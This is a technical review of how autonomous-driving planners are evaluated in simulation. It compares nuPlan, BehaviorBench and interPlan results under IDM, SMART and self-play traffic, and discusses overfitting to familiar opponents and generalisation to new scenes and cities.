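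A model of typical drivers leaves out some of the drivers a planner most needs to handle. Several entrants to the Waymo challenge designed their models to avoid collisions. Montali and colleagues object that distracted drivers and near misses are part of real traffic, and that Waymo's recordings contain few of them. They also describe a method that discards simulated futures containing a crash. This could remove crashes that the ego vehicle caused, which would make a bad planner look safe. Simulated traffic that avoids collisions too well also makes a bad planner look safe.

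To estimate how often a planner would fail on real roads, a tester needs traffic in which each kind of driver is about as common as on those roads. Of BehaviorBench's models, SMART comes closest to this. The proportions matter much less when the aim is to find out whether a planner has a weakness, as long as each driver behaves in a way that some real driver might. The aggressive profile often meets that condition, since people do tailgate and weave through queues. When it does, failures among aggressive cars are evidence of a weakness, but their rate is not an estimate of the crash rate on real roads.

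The oddest behaviour needs checking case by case. A tester could look at what the other car did just before a failure and rerun the scene with SMART controlling that car. If the planner fails again, the failure doesn't depend on the odd behaviour. If it succeeds, the tester has to judge whether a real driver might have behaved as the other car did in the original run. The cautious car that never entered the intersection is a borderline case because it resembles a very hesitant driver or a breakdown, and a planner should be able to handle both.

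## How planner scores change when the traffic changes

A tester can measure how much a planner's score depends on the other cars by keeping the scenes, the planner and the scoring fixed and replacing only the traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues did this in nuPlan by replacing IDM cars with SMART cars. In BehaviorBench, Distelzweig and colleagues ran every planner against eight kinds of traffic.

### SMART cars in place of IDM cars

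The nuPlan study tested 13 planners as released, without retraining. A fourteenth entry replayed the human driver's recorded path. Each entry drove 1,090 scenes from Val14 and the 280 scenes of Test14-hard, a set on which PDM-Closed does badly. The table gives nuPlan's closed-loop score, out of 100, for nine of the entries.

| Planner | Type | Val14, IDM | Val14, SMART | Test14-hard, IDM | Test14-hard, SMART |
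|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed human | recording | 80 | 76 | 69 | 64 |
| IDM planner | rules | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PLUTO | hybrid | 87 | 84 | 76 | 69 |
| GameFormer | hybrid | 82 | 78 | 70 | 62 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |
| UrbanDriver | imitation | 51 | 43 | 41 | 38 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |

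Nearly every score fell. The scores for time to collision, progress, comfort and at-fault collisions got worse, while those for staying on the road and keeping to the speed limit hardly changed. Hagedorn and colleagues attribute the drops to IDM cars being passive.

They also conclude that IDM traffic distorts the ranking of planners, but their Val14 scores give little support for this. CaRL goes from a three-way tie for first place to a one-point lead, a tie in the middle breaks, and two weak planners near the bottom swap places. Otherwise the 13 planners rank in the same order with either kind of traffic. On Test14-hard, two pairs of neighbouring planners swap places.

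The size of the drop differs between types of planner. On Val14, the six imitation-learning planners lost 5.2 points on average, the four hybrids 3.3 and the two rule-based planners 2.0. On Test14-hard, imitation-learning planners lost the least, at 2.8 points, while hybrids lost 4.8 and rule-based planners 4.5. Hagedorn and colleagues take this to mean that rules stabilise driving in simple scenes but can't express the negotiation that hard scenes need.

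That may be right, but the averages are fragile. The rule-based reversal comes entirely from the plain IDM planner, which lost nothing on Val14 but 7 points on Test14-hard. PDM-Closed lost 4 points on Val14 and 2 on Test14-hard. Three of the six imitation-learning planners scored 43 or less on Test14-hard even with IDM traffic. nuPlan gives zero to a run with an at-fault collision, so a planner that already causes a collision in a scene cannot score lower there when the traffic gets harder.

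### A human driver who ignores the traffic

The replayed human driver also lost points, 4 on Val14 and 5 on Test14-hard. The ego vehicle repeats a path that a person chose in response to other cars, and those cars now move differently. If the person drove through a junction because the crossing car had stopped, the replay drives through even when the simulated car doesn't stop. The lower scores are therefore not evidence that people drive badly among SMART cars.

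The same recording scores 94 when the other cars also replay their recorded motion. The fall to 80 with IDM cars and 76 with SMART cars therefore measures how badly a fixed path fits the changed traffic. The score of 76 is further reason to doubt the displacement error of 0.75 m that the nuPlan study gives for SMART. If SMART cars stayed that close to their recorded paths, the replayed human driver would meet almost the original traffic and should score nearer 94 than 80.

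The 13 planners lost 3.9 points on average on Val14, about as much as the replay control, which doesn't react to anything. A loss of this size is therefore weak evidence that a planner interacts poorly, because SMART traffic may leave less room for everybody.

### Dense lane changes

SMART traffic isn't harder in every type of scene. In Hagedorn and colleagues' breakdown of the Val14 results, scores fell less, or even rose, in lane changes, when starting a turn and when crossing at traffic lights. The extreme case was the IDM planner, whose score rose by up to 12% when SMART cars replaced IDM cars, since neither the planner nor the IDM cars take account of the next lane.

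The researchers then ran 30 lane-change scenes from interPlan, ten at each of three traffic densities. Each cell gives the score with IDM traffic, then with SMART traffic.

| Planner | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM planner | 63 → 59 | 62 → 58 | 63 → 53 |
| PDM-Closed | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| DTPP | 65 → 58 | 66 → 56 | 73 → 24 |
| PlanTF | 50 → 34 | 41 → 37 | 74 → 42 |
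| GC-PGP | 27 → 35 | 17 → 10 | 61 → 0 |
| Diffusion Planner | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |
| CaRL | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |

At high traffic density, scores fell much further for most planners with learned components than for rule-based ones. Hagedorn and colleagues describe this as abrupt failure outside the training distribution and say that rule-based planners fail gracefully by not changing lanes.

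The contrast is partly due to how nuPlan scores driving. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, yet it scored 61 or 62 at every density with IDM traffic because nuPlan gives partial credit for driving safely along the wrong lane. Each average also covers only ten scenes, so one scene that goes from full marks to zero lowers it by 10 points, and CaRL's fall of 37 could come from four scenes. With IDM traffic, CaRL scored 38 at medium density and 66 at high density. Density does not plausibly explain that rise, which probably comes from the particular scenes.

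CaRL learned to drive among IDM cars, and the researchers attribute its drop in score partly to that. But DTPP and PlanTF, which learned from recorded human driving, also lost 49 and 32 points. Scores from two kinds of traffic don't show whether a planner has adapted to IDM cars or merely finds crowded traffic hard. The tester also needs to know what each planner trained against and how planners trained differently score in the same traffic.

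### Eight kinds of traffic

BehaviorBench comes closer to this, because some of its planners also serve as its traffic. The planners are the IDM, PDM-Closed, SMART, the plain self-play policy with the simple reward, and a hybrid. The eight traffic settings are IDM cars, self-play cars, SMART cars, replayed human drivers, the aggressive, normal and cautious profiles, and a mixture of the three profiles.

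A run scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Successful runs earn up to 100 for comfort, alignment with the lane and staying near its centre. These are the averages over the 1,000 scenes of Interactive1k for six of the eight settings, with the self-play and hybrid figures averaged over three training runs:

| Planner | IDM | Self-play | SMART | Replay | Aggressive | Cautious |
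|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15.1 | 20.6 | 15.7 | 12.2 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| PDM-Closed | 24.1 | 29.2 | 30.4 | 20.7 | 20.8 | 8.4 |
| SMART | 28.1 | 33.8 | 36.8 | 38.3 | 23.7 | 10.0 |
| Self-play | 45.1 | 59.5 | 47.2 | 37.1 | 46.5 | 40.1 |
| Hybrid | 57.1 | 74.0 | 62.9 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 39.1 |

PDM-Closed scores over 90 on Val14 but does badly here because it reached the goal in only a quarter of the scenes with IDM traffic. In cautious traffic, cars that keep yielding block the lane, and PDM-Closed waits behind them because it can't overtake. Its score falls from 24.1 to 8.4, while the self-play planner loses only 5 points.

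As in nuPlan, changing the traffic changes the scores a lot but has little effect on the planners' ranking. On Interactive1k, the self-play planner beats IDM, PDM-Closed and SMART in every setting except replay, where SMART is 1.2 points ahead. On Random1k, 1,000 scenes drawn at random from the same recordings, the traffic determines whether PDM-Closed or the self-play planner scores higher. PDM-Closed wins with IDM cars (63.9 to 58.1), self-play cars, SMART cars and replayed humans. The self-play planner wins with the aggressive, normal and cautious profiles and their mixture, for example by 52.3 to 47.7 with cautious cars. A benchmark with only IDM traffic would therefore have ranked PDM-Closed above the self-play planner on ordinary scenes.

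The two studies also agree about SMART traffic more than they seem to. In BehaviorBench, replacing IDM cars with SMART cars raised all five scores on Interactive1k by 0.6 to 8.6 points and lowered all five on Random1k by 0.9 to 2.8. This fits the Val14 breakdown, where scores fell least in interactive scenes. The dense interPlan scenes show the opposite pattern, probably because responsive neighbouring cars help only when they have room to make way.

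### Familiar opponents or easier traffic

The self-play planner scores 14.4 points more among self-play cars than among IDM cars. Part of this gain may be overfitting, meaning that the planner has learned the habits of its training opponents rather than how to drive among cars in general. But PDM-Closed, which has never trained against any opponents, also gains 5.1 points from the same change, so part of the gain comes from self-play traffic being easier to drive in.

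Only the difference between the two gains points to familiarity with the opponent:

$$\text{familiarity} = \left(S^{\text{self-play}}_{\text{self-play traffic}} - S^{\text{self-play}}_{\text{IDM traffic}}\right) - \left(S^{\text{other}}_{\text{self-play traffic}} - S^{\text{other}}_{\text{IDM traffic}}\right)$$

Here the superscript names the planner. With PDM-Closed as the other planner this gives 14.4 − 5.1 = 9.3 points. The IDM planner and SMART gain similar amounts to PDM-Closed, so the choice hardly matters:

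| Planner | Gain, Interactive1k | Gain, Random1k | At-fault collisions, IDM traffic | At-fault collisions, self-play traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| PDM-Closed | 5.1 | 3.2 | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| SMART | 5.7 | 0.3 | 14.3% | 3.5% |
| Self-play | 14.4 | 6.5 | 4.0% | 0.5% |

The collision rates are for Interactive1k. The self-play planner's gain exceeds the average gain of the other three planners by about 9 points on Interactive1k and 4 on Random1k. The standard deviation of its score across training runs was 2.6 points in IDM traffic and 1.4 in self-play traffic, so the 9-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

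This calculation is weak because it compares gains in points between planners that start from very different levels. In proportion, the IDM planner's gain (36%) is larger than the self-play planner's (32%). Counting failures instead again supports the familiarity explanation. The self-play planner missed its goal in 198 scenes with IDM traffic and 31 with self-play traffic, a drop of 84%, while the other three planners' misses fell by 7 to 11%.

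The other weakness, which is harder to fix, is that the comparison planners are all timid or limited. PDM-Closed can't use a gap in the next lane even when the self-play cars open one. An assertive planner with no experience of self-play traffic might also gain a lot. BehaviorBench's reward-conditioned network is a candidate, but Distelzweig and colleagues tested it as a planner only among IDM cars. Until someone tests such a planner in self-play traffic, 9 points is best read as an upper estimate on these scenes.

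The collision column supports the same caution. SMART's at-fault collisions fell to a quarter when self-play cars replaced IDM cars, although SMART had not encountered self-play cars before either. Self-play cars evidently avoid collisions well, which helps any planner that gets into dangerous situations. The self-play planner's rate fell to an eighth, but its familiarity with these cars may account for only part of that drop.

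The calculation also reflects SMART's familiarity with human driving, which it learned from recordings. On Interactive1k, replacing IDM cars with replayed human drivers raised SMART's score by 10.2 points and lowered the scores of the IDM planner, PDM-Closed and the self-play planner by 2.9, 3.4 and 8.0 points, respectively.

Distelzweig and colleagues show that a pure self-play planner has a clear advantage among familiar opponents. On the interactive scenes, however, it still beat the other three planners in seven of the eight settings, so their conclusion that such policies "fail to generalize to other traffic agent behaviors" is too strong.

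### More training in the same traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether self-play policies lose their dependence on familiar opponents if they train for long enough. They evaluated saved versions of their policies throughout a training run of 10¹¹ steps, which is about 320 years of driving at a tenth of a second per step.

With the simple reward, the policy's at-fault collision rate among self-play cars was close to zero at every stage. Among IDM cars it was about ten times as high and fluctuated without steadily improving. A policy trained with a richer reward, which also covered comfort and lane keeping, showed the same pattern with a wider gap. The result applies only to scaling the number of training steps with a fixed reward, not to larger networks or more varied opponents.

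The self-play planner had the most trouble with replayed human drivers. It was at fault in collisions in 21.2% of the Interactive1k scenes with replayed traffic, compared with 3.1% for PDM-Closed. In training, every other car tried as hard as it did to avoid a crash, so the policy could learn to pull out and rely on the other car to make room. Replayed cars never make room, so this is an extreme test, but the result suggests that the policy relies on others to prevent some of its collisions.

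Policies trained without self-play can also depend on the traffic they trained with. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained some policies only against replayed human drivers. These had an at-fault collision rate of 0.2 to 0.3% among replayed drivers and 0.8 to 1.2% when copies of the policy drove all the cars. A policy trained only among cars on fixed paths has no practice with cars that respond, and it does worse when moved to self-play traffic, the reverse of the pattern for self-play policies.

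### A hybrid of rules and self-play

PDM-Closed is safe but gets stuck, and the self-play policy reaches its goals but collides. Distelzweig and colleagues combined them in a planner called PDM+PPO, after PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that trained the policy. At each step it works as follows:

1. PDM-Closed generates and scores its usual 15 proposals.
2. If at least one scores above zero, the car follows the best one.
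3. If all score zero, because each would collide, leave the road or make no progress, the self-play policy takes over and offers its eight most probable actions.
4. The planner simulates each action for one second, assuming that the other cars keep a constant speed, scores the results with the benchmark's own formula and carries out the best.

The rules therefore handle routine driving, and the policy takes over in situations they can't handle. The final check filters out some of the policy's rougher actions.

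The hybrid has the best score in all but one column of the table above. Among IDM cars, it reached the goal in 77% of scenes, close to the policy's 80%, and its at-fault collision rate was 0.8%, compared with 4.0% for the policy and 1.7% for PDM-Closed. These rates, like the collision rates in the earlier table, seem to come from a single training run. The hybrid may score higher partly because it chooses its fallback actions with the same formula used to score it.

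It still fails in several ways:

- **Replayed traffic:** it was at fault in collisions in 11.5% of the interactive scenes. That is about half the self-play policy's rate but nearly four times that of PDM-Closed. The constant-speed check covers only one second, too short to expose many of the merges that need the other driver's help.
- **Cautious traffic:** it scored 39.1, slightly below the self-play policy alone, and reached its goal in 60% of scenes compared with the policy's 70%. PDM-Closed keeps control as long as any proposal scores above zero, so the hybrid may spend too long creeping along behind hesitant cars before the policy gets its turn.
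- **Comfort:** its comfort score on Interactive1k was between 35 and 48 out of 100, depending on the traffic, compared with 84 to 91 for PDM-Closed.
- **Familiar opponents:** it gained 16.9 points when self-play cars replaced IDM cars, more than the policy did. The part of the hybrid that handles the difficult moments is the part with the dependence on self-play traffic.

Making the fallback look further ahead doesn't fix this. On Interactive1k, the score peaked at horizons of about a second or less and then declined. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute the decline to the forecast, in which other cars never respond to the ego vehicle, making the planner too conservative over longer horizons.

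The hybrid adds little on the established benchmarks. It scored 92.5 to PDM-Closed's 92.1 on Val14, and 43.2 to 41.7 on interPlan. nuPlan was too slow for the one-second simulations, so the fallback there took the policy's most probable action.

### Training among varied drivers

Another remedy is to vary the training traffic so much that no test traffic looks entirely new. The main example is GigaFlow, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* to train one reward-conditioned network to control every road user, up to 150 in each simulated world. Some simulated drivers were cautious, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic.

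Each driver receives only its own weights. The network also has no memory, so it can't infer another driver's type from its past behaviour. It has to choose actions that are reasonably safe with any type of driver.

The researchers added erratic drivers to the training. Up to 5% of the agents occasionally could not see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments. The network's input does not identify these agents, and the researchers left their experience out of the training data so that the network learned to cope with such drivers without imitating them. This addresses a weakness of plain self-play, in which a policy can learn to rely on others to make room, because the policy now sometimes meets drivers that haven't seen it.

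The resulting policy did well in traffic it had never trained in. In Waymax, a simulator that starts from Waymo's recordings, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes with IDM cars, or 0.4%. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed these collisions and judged that only five were both avoidable and their policy's fault. Many of the rest began with vehicles already overlapping or involved an IDM car that swerved into the ego vehicle. The policy also beat the previous best results on Val14 with IDM traffic and in CARLA.

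These results are good evidence that a self-play policy can cope with rule-based cars, the same change in traffic that BehaviorBench's plain policy handled poorly. They are weaker evidence that it can cope with human drivers. IDM variants drove the cars in both nuPlan and Waymax, and CARLA's cars also follow rules, although the paper's abstract describes tests "amidst human drivers". None of these tests used SMART cars or replayed drivers.

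A full run of this training simulates 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in just under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the reported cost of under $5 per million km, a run costs less than $8,000. BehaviorBench's policies took about 20 hours to train on eight processors of a different type.

The larger burden is design work. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that reward conditioning replaces the search for a good reward with a search for a good distribution of reward weights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also used automated searches to tune their training settings, and they repeatedly trained policies and watched videos of the crashes to find rare simulator bugs. GigaFlow is closed source, so others can't simply build on that work.

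### Which ingredient matters

GigaFlow differs from plain self-play in its varied rewards, erratic drivers, randomised vehicles and larger scale, so comparing the two doesn't show which of these made the difference. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) provide a little evidence in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, an attempt to rebuild the system. They trained reward-conditioned policies on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with networks a tenth the size of GigaFlow's and no drivers that brake at random or fail to see others.

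The conditioning produced varied drivers. Each agent drew a collision-penalty weight between 0 and 1, and agents with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only 19% of pairs of agents would include one by chance. But both policies were much less robust than GigaFlow's. With IDM traffic in Waymax, they collided in 2.2% and 4.3% of scenes, compared with 0.4% for GigaFlow's.

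Sisask and colleagues list over-reliance on the cooperation of other vehicles among the causes. However, in nearly a third of the 56 Waymax failures they examined, the ego vehicle hit the edge of the road, and another fifth began with a vehicle appearing in front of or inside it. Training experience doesn't explain the results by itself either. The better policy had 57 simulated years of training and the worse one 630, though their network designs also differed.

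In BehaviorBench, the reward-conditioned network, set to the normal profile, had an at-fault collision rate of 3.7% among IDM cars on Interactive1k, compared with 4.0% for the plain self-play policy. The two also had different rewards and action spaces, but at this scale conditioning on varied rewards evidently did not bring the large drop in collisions that GigaFlow's results might suggest. GigaFlow's robustness seems more likely to depend on several ingredients together, and the erratic drivers are worth testing separately because they are easy to add.

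### A small amount of human driving

Varied rewards still don't teach a policy how people drive. Cornelisse and colleagues instead trained a small network to imitate as little as 30 minutes of recorded human driving, then trained a policy by self-play with an added penalty for straying from that network's choices. Apart from this penalty, the reward covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road.

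In tests on 10,000 unseen scenes, plain self-play had an at-fault collision rate of 2.1% among replayed human drivers, compared with 0.7% for the version with 30 minutes of human data. The collision rate among copies of the policy also fell, from 1.0% to 0.2%. Training took 15 hours on a single consumer graphics processor.

These figures are much lower than BehaviorBench's 21.2% for a self-play policy among replayed drivers, and even its 9.5% on Random1k. The studies differ in their training set-ups and rules for assigning fault, so only comparisons within each study are safe.

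The crashes also became less severe. With three hours of data or less, the share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph fell from 23% to 2%. The policy drove more patiently, taking an average of 64 steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for plain self-play. The at-fault rate still rose to between 2.1 and 2.8% on the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, even though this patience should help among drivers who don't make room.

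*SPACeR*, a related method, uses a large traffic model trained on recordings to reward human-like driving during self-play, which requires far more human data. *CounterPlay* (2026), another, continues training after self-play by retrying the policy's own failures with different reward weights.

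## Testing on new scenes, new cities and disturbed states

Unfamiliar drivers are only one thing that can make a planner fail. Suppose a developer builds a planner from Boston recordings and tests it on merges. The test might use an ordinary Boston merge from a different day, or a rarer scene, such as a merge just before a crash site. It might use a merge in Pittsburgh, where the roads are different and drivers may keep different gaps. The planner might also end up in an unusual position, such as half a metre off the lane centre after several small steering errors.

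A planner that copes with one kind of change, such as a new city, may fail at another, such as a disturbed position, so a score on "unseen scenes" is hard to interpret without knowing how the scenes are new. Most common test splits cover new or rare scenes, but not new cities or disturbed positions.

### Ordinary scenes

In 2023, Dauner and colleagues built the Val14 benchmark from nuPlan's recordings. nuPlan sorts its scenes into types, such as starting a left turn or changing lanes, and that year's challenge used 14 of them. The researchers took 100 scenes of each type, or every scene available if there were fewer, for a total of 1,118. Their challenge entry's Val14 scores were within one point of its official results on all three of nuPlan's measures, so Val14 was a good substitute for the hidden test set once the leaderboard had closed.

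Val14's scenes are mostly routine and come from the same four cities as the training recordings. Random1k also contains ordinary scenes, but Distelzweig and colleagues drew its 1,000 scenes uniformly from Waymo's validation recordings instead of balancing the scene types, so each type appears about as often in the split as in the recordings.

Learned policies can do very well on new scenes similar to those they were trained on. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained policies on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 Waymo scenes and tested them on 10,000 held-out scenes. With 10,000 or more training scenes, performance did not differ significantly between training and test scenes. On the test scenes, an average of 99.81% of cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road.

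These percentages are averages over all the cars in a scene, including many that start right beside their goals and only have to stay put. Excluding these cars lowers the goal rate to 99.4%. Small failure rates per car also add up across a scene, so at least one car failed in about 9% of the test scenes.

The result is strong evidence of generalisation to new scenes, but not to new drivers. The same policy controlled every car, so no car behaved in a way that the policy had not met in training. The test therefore does not show how the policy would cope with unfamiliar traffic, such as the IDM cars that BehaviorBench's self-play policies had trouble with.

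The policy was also weak in rare scenes. Roundabouts made up 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates. Cornelisse and colleagues also edited 13 scenes so that each of the 27 cars had its goal behind it, and the share of cars reaching their goals fell from 100% to 53.5%. Fifteen minutes of further training on those 13 scenes brought it back to 100%. They measured the recovery on the same scenes, though, so the policy may have learned those scenes rather than how to turn round in general.

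### How testers pick hard scenes

A simple way to find hard scenes is to run a good planner and keep the scenes it does badly on. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenes of each of the 14 types and kept the 20 lowest-scoring scenes from each. These 280 scenes form Test14-hard. For comparison, they drew another 20 scenes of each type at random to form Test14-random.

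This method is unfair to the planner whose scores are used to pick the scenes. If planners A and B each fail independently in 10 out of 100 scenes, the 20 scenes on which A scored lowest include all ten of A's failures but, on average, only two of B's. A then fails in half of these "hard" scenes and B in about a tenth, although they fail equally often across all 100 scenes.

The scores show signs of this. With replayed traffic, PDM-Closed fell from 90 on Test14-random to 65 on Test14-hard. The other planners lost between 12 and 20 points, apart from a hybrid that drives in the same way as PDM-Closed. Cheng and colleagues concluded that rule-based planners struggle to generalise to rare situations and that their own imitation planner, PlanTF, generalises better, since its score fell only from 86 to 73. But some of that difference must come from the selection. With IDM traffic, PDM-Closed still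 beat PlanTF on the hard set, 75 to 62.

Test14-hard also seems to be hard for PDM-Closed in particular, rather than for rule-based planners in general. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) tested a lattice planner, a textbook method that generates a grid of candidate trajectories along the route and picks the one with the lowest penalty. It scored 79.3 on Test14-hard with IDM traffic, about four points above PDM-Closed, but scored 2.8 points below PDM-Closed on Val14 with replayed traffic. *RAD-LAD* (2026) similarly argues that "long-tail" benchmarks partly reflect PDM-Closed's own design limits.

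Keeping the worst scenes also collects the simulator's mistakes. The researchers behind *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* tried the method on Val14 and examined the 51 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60:

| Cause of the low score | Scenes |
|---|---|
| Ego vehicle started off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
| An object suddenly appeared in front of the ego vehicle | 7 |
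| IDM cars drove dangerously, for example through a red light | 8 |
| Basic planner failure, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |
| Collision with a replayed pedestrian | 6 |
| Collision at a merge with an IDM car that ignored the next lane | 4 |

In at least 28 of the 51 scenes, the simulation was at fault rather than the planner. Test14-hard uses different scenes but the same procedure, so it probably contains many such cases. The human drivers' recorded paths also suggest this, since with replayed traffic they score 94 on Test14-random but only 86 on Test14-hard.

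None of the 51 scenes contained an interactive lane change, so the researchers made their own hard scenes by editing nuPlan's. They added parked vehicles, traffic cones, crashed cars or pedestrians, or moved the goal to another lane. The resulting benchmark, interPlan, has ten scenes in each of eight categories:

- passing a construction zone
- passing an accident site
- jaywalking pedestrians
- nudging around a parked vehicle
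- overtaking a parked vehicle through the oncoming lane
- changing lanes in light, medium and heavy traffic (three categories)

In the lane-change scenes, some IDM cars brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, and others react only once it has fully merged. The jaywalkers step out when the ego vehicle approaches, so the planner always has a chance to respond, unlike with nuPlan's replayed pedestrians.

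Every planner scored far lower on interPlan than on Val14. PDM-Closed fell from 92 to 42, and the best learned planners, DTPP and PDM-Open, each scored 25. PDM-Closed scored 0 at accident sites, where it stopped behind the wreck. An IDM planner with MOBIL reached the goal lane in 52% of the lane-change scenes but collided in 20%, sometimes because it wrongly predicted that a car approaching from behind would brake.

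interPlan's main weakness is its size. One scene can change a category's score by 10 points, and PDM-Closed's 9 for overtaking came from a single scene with no oncoming traffic. Its designers also added the lane changes precisely because lane-following planners did so well on nuPlan, so the choice of categories works against PDM-Closed as well.

### Scoring how interactive a scene is

Distelzweig and colleagues avoided using a planner to choose the scenes for Interactive1k. They calculated an interactivity score from the recorded driving:

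$$S = \lambda \sum_i w_i \min\left(\frac{c_i}{\tau_i},\, 1\right)$$

Each *c* is a measurement, τ is the value past which further changes in *c* have no effect, and *w* is the weight of *c*. The factor λ is 1 if the ego vehicle has to turn or change lanes to reach its goal, and 0.5 otherwise.

| Measurement | Weight | Stops counting at |
|---|---|---|
| Road users whose path crosses the ego vehicle's | 0.30 | 4 |
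| Time steps with a time to collision below 3 s | 0.20 | 60 |
| Changes in the ego vehicle's acceleration, counting more when others are close | 0.15 | 60 |
| Changes in its steering, counting more when others are close | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Road users within 40 m at the start | 0.10 | 10 |
| Distance to the goal (m) | 0.10 | 100 |

In a hypothetical merge, the ego vehicle's path crosses those of two other cars, and the time to collision is below 3 seconds for a total of 30 steps (three seconds). The acceleration and steering changes are each half the maximum that counts, ten road users are nearby and the goal is 50 m away. The terms add up to 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.075 + 0.075 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.55. The same measurements on a straight road with no lane change would give 0.275.

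Interactive1k consists of the 1,000 highest-scoring scenes in Waymo's validation recordings. A scene without a turn or lane change can't score above 0.5, so the split contains mainly scenes with these manoeuvres. Planners that only follow their lane are therefore at a disadvantage.

Some of the difficulty is probably artificial. Two paths count as crossing even if the other car passed several seconds earlier, and at many intersections a traffic light kept the two cars apart. BehaviorBench doesn't simulate traffic lights or stop signs, so in the test those cars may arrive together.

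### Rules and learning since 2023

In 2023, Dauner and colleagues made the best-known claim about generalisation on nuPlan, that rule-based planners do it well. The plain IDM planner had scored 77 on Val14 with IDM traffic and 76 with replayed traffic. PlanCNN, the best learned planner in their comparison, scored 72 and 73, and PDM-Closed was far ahead of both. This contradicted a common argument for learned planners, that hand-written rules fail to generalise. But Val14 contains only new scenes in familiar cities, and Dauner and colleagues noted that they had not specifically tested unseen towns or new types of scene.

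Learned planners have since improved a great deal on the same test. *G2DP* (2026) lists scores for several recent imitation planners, which are set beside PDM-Closed here:

| Planner | Val14, replay | Val14, IDM | Test14-hard, replay | Test14-hard, IDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 93 | 92 | 65 | 75 |
| PlanTF | 84 | 77 | 70 | 62 |
| Diffusion Planner | 90 | 83 | 76 | 69 |
| Flow Planner | 90 | 83 | 76 | 70 |

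The imitation planners come close to PDM-Closed on Val14 with replayed traffic but trail it by at least nine points with IDM traffic. On Test14-hard, they beat it only with replayed traffic.

In 2025, CaRL, trained with reinforcement learning, became the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed on Val14 with both replayed and IDM traffic, scoring 93.9 and 93.1. According to *CaRL*, about 2.5 of those points came from changing the reward to match the trade-offs in nuPlan's score and doubling the training to a billion steps. Without those changes, CaRL would have been slightly behind PDM-Closed, whose own scoring also imitates nuPlan's.

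Planners that combine rules and learning score even higher on Val14. *Mosaic* (2026) describes a system that combines the two and set new best scores with both kinds of traffic.

Rule-based planners still outperform imitation-learned planners in rarer scenes. *Dash2Sim* (2026) turns dashcam videos of roadworks into simulated scenes. With replayed traffic, PDM-Closed beat all the purely learned planners by 20 to 35 points, and PLUTO, which adds a rule-based safety mechanism to a learned planner, scored best. The comparison included no planner trained by reinforcement learning. The 2023 finding therefore still holds fairly well against imitation, but not against reinforcement learning.

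### Drivers in four cities

Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving*, compared driving in nuPlan's four cities. The gaps between cars differed clearly between cities, and drivers in Boston kept smaller minimum gaps than drivers in Pittsburgh. They also fitted the IDM to each city by trying many parameter combinations and keeping the one whose simulated cars stayed closest to the recorded positions.

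The table gives the fitted values. The last two columns show the IDM formula's results with these values for a driver travelling at 8 m/s, behind a car at the same speed and behind one going 4 m/s slower.

| City | Standstill distance (m) | Time gap (s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Desired gap, same speed (m) | Desired gap, slower car ahead (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 13 | 19 |
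| Pittsburgh | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6 | 14 |
| Las Vegas | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 23 |
| Singapore | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 15 | 26 |

Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that drivers in Boston and Las Vegas tailgate more than those in Pittsburgh and Singapore. The standstill distances are consistent with this, but the desired gaps are not. At 8 m/s, the fitted desired gap for Boston is more than twice the one for Pittsburgh. The fitting may partly explain the mismatch. A longer time gap and stronger acceleration can roughly cancel out, so quite different parameters may reproduce the recorded positions about equally well. The researchers also describe the measured gap as the distance between the recording car and the vehicle ahead. If so, it depends on who was driving nuPlan's cars as well as on local habits.

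If the fitted time gaps are even roughly right, though, the differences are large enough to matter. A planner that forecasts Boston's 1.5-second gap would be wrong by two-thirds among drivers who keep 0.5 seconds, an error between the 40% and 80% cuts in the BARK lane-change experiment.

Drivers also vary within a city. When Vasudevan and colleagues fitted the IDM to each recording separately and grouped the results, planning worked best with 16 groups, far more than the number of cities. Their planner, AdaptiveDriver, is PDM-Closed with a different forecast. A neural network uses the last two seconds of traffic to pick one of the 16 groups, and the planner predicts the other cars with that group's IDM.

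The researchers trained AdaptiveDriver's network on three cities and ran the planner in the fourth. Compared with training on all four, the score fell by at most 0.4 points with IDM traffic and 0.8 with replayed traffic. These small drops are weak evidence of generalisation. nuPlan's IDM cars use the same parameters in every city, so only the replayed traffic preserves local driving habits. AdaptiveDriver also consists mostly of rules that need no training data, so holding out a city affects only a small part of it.

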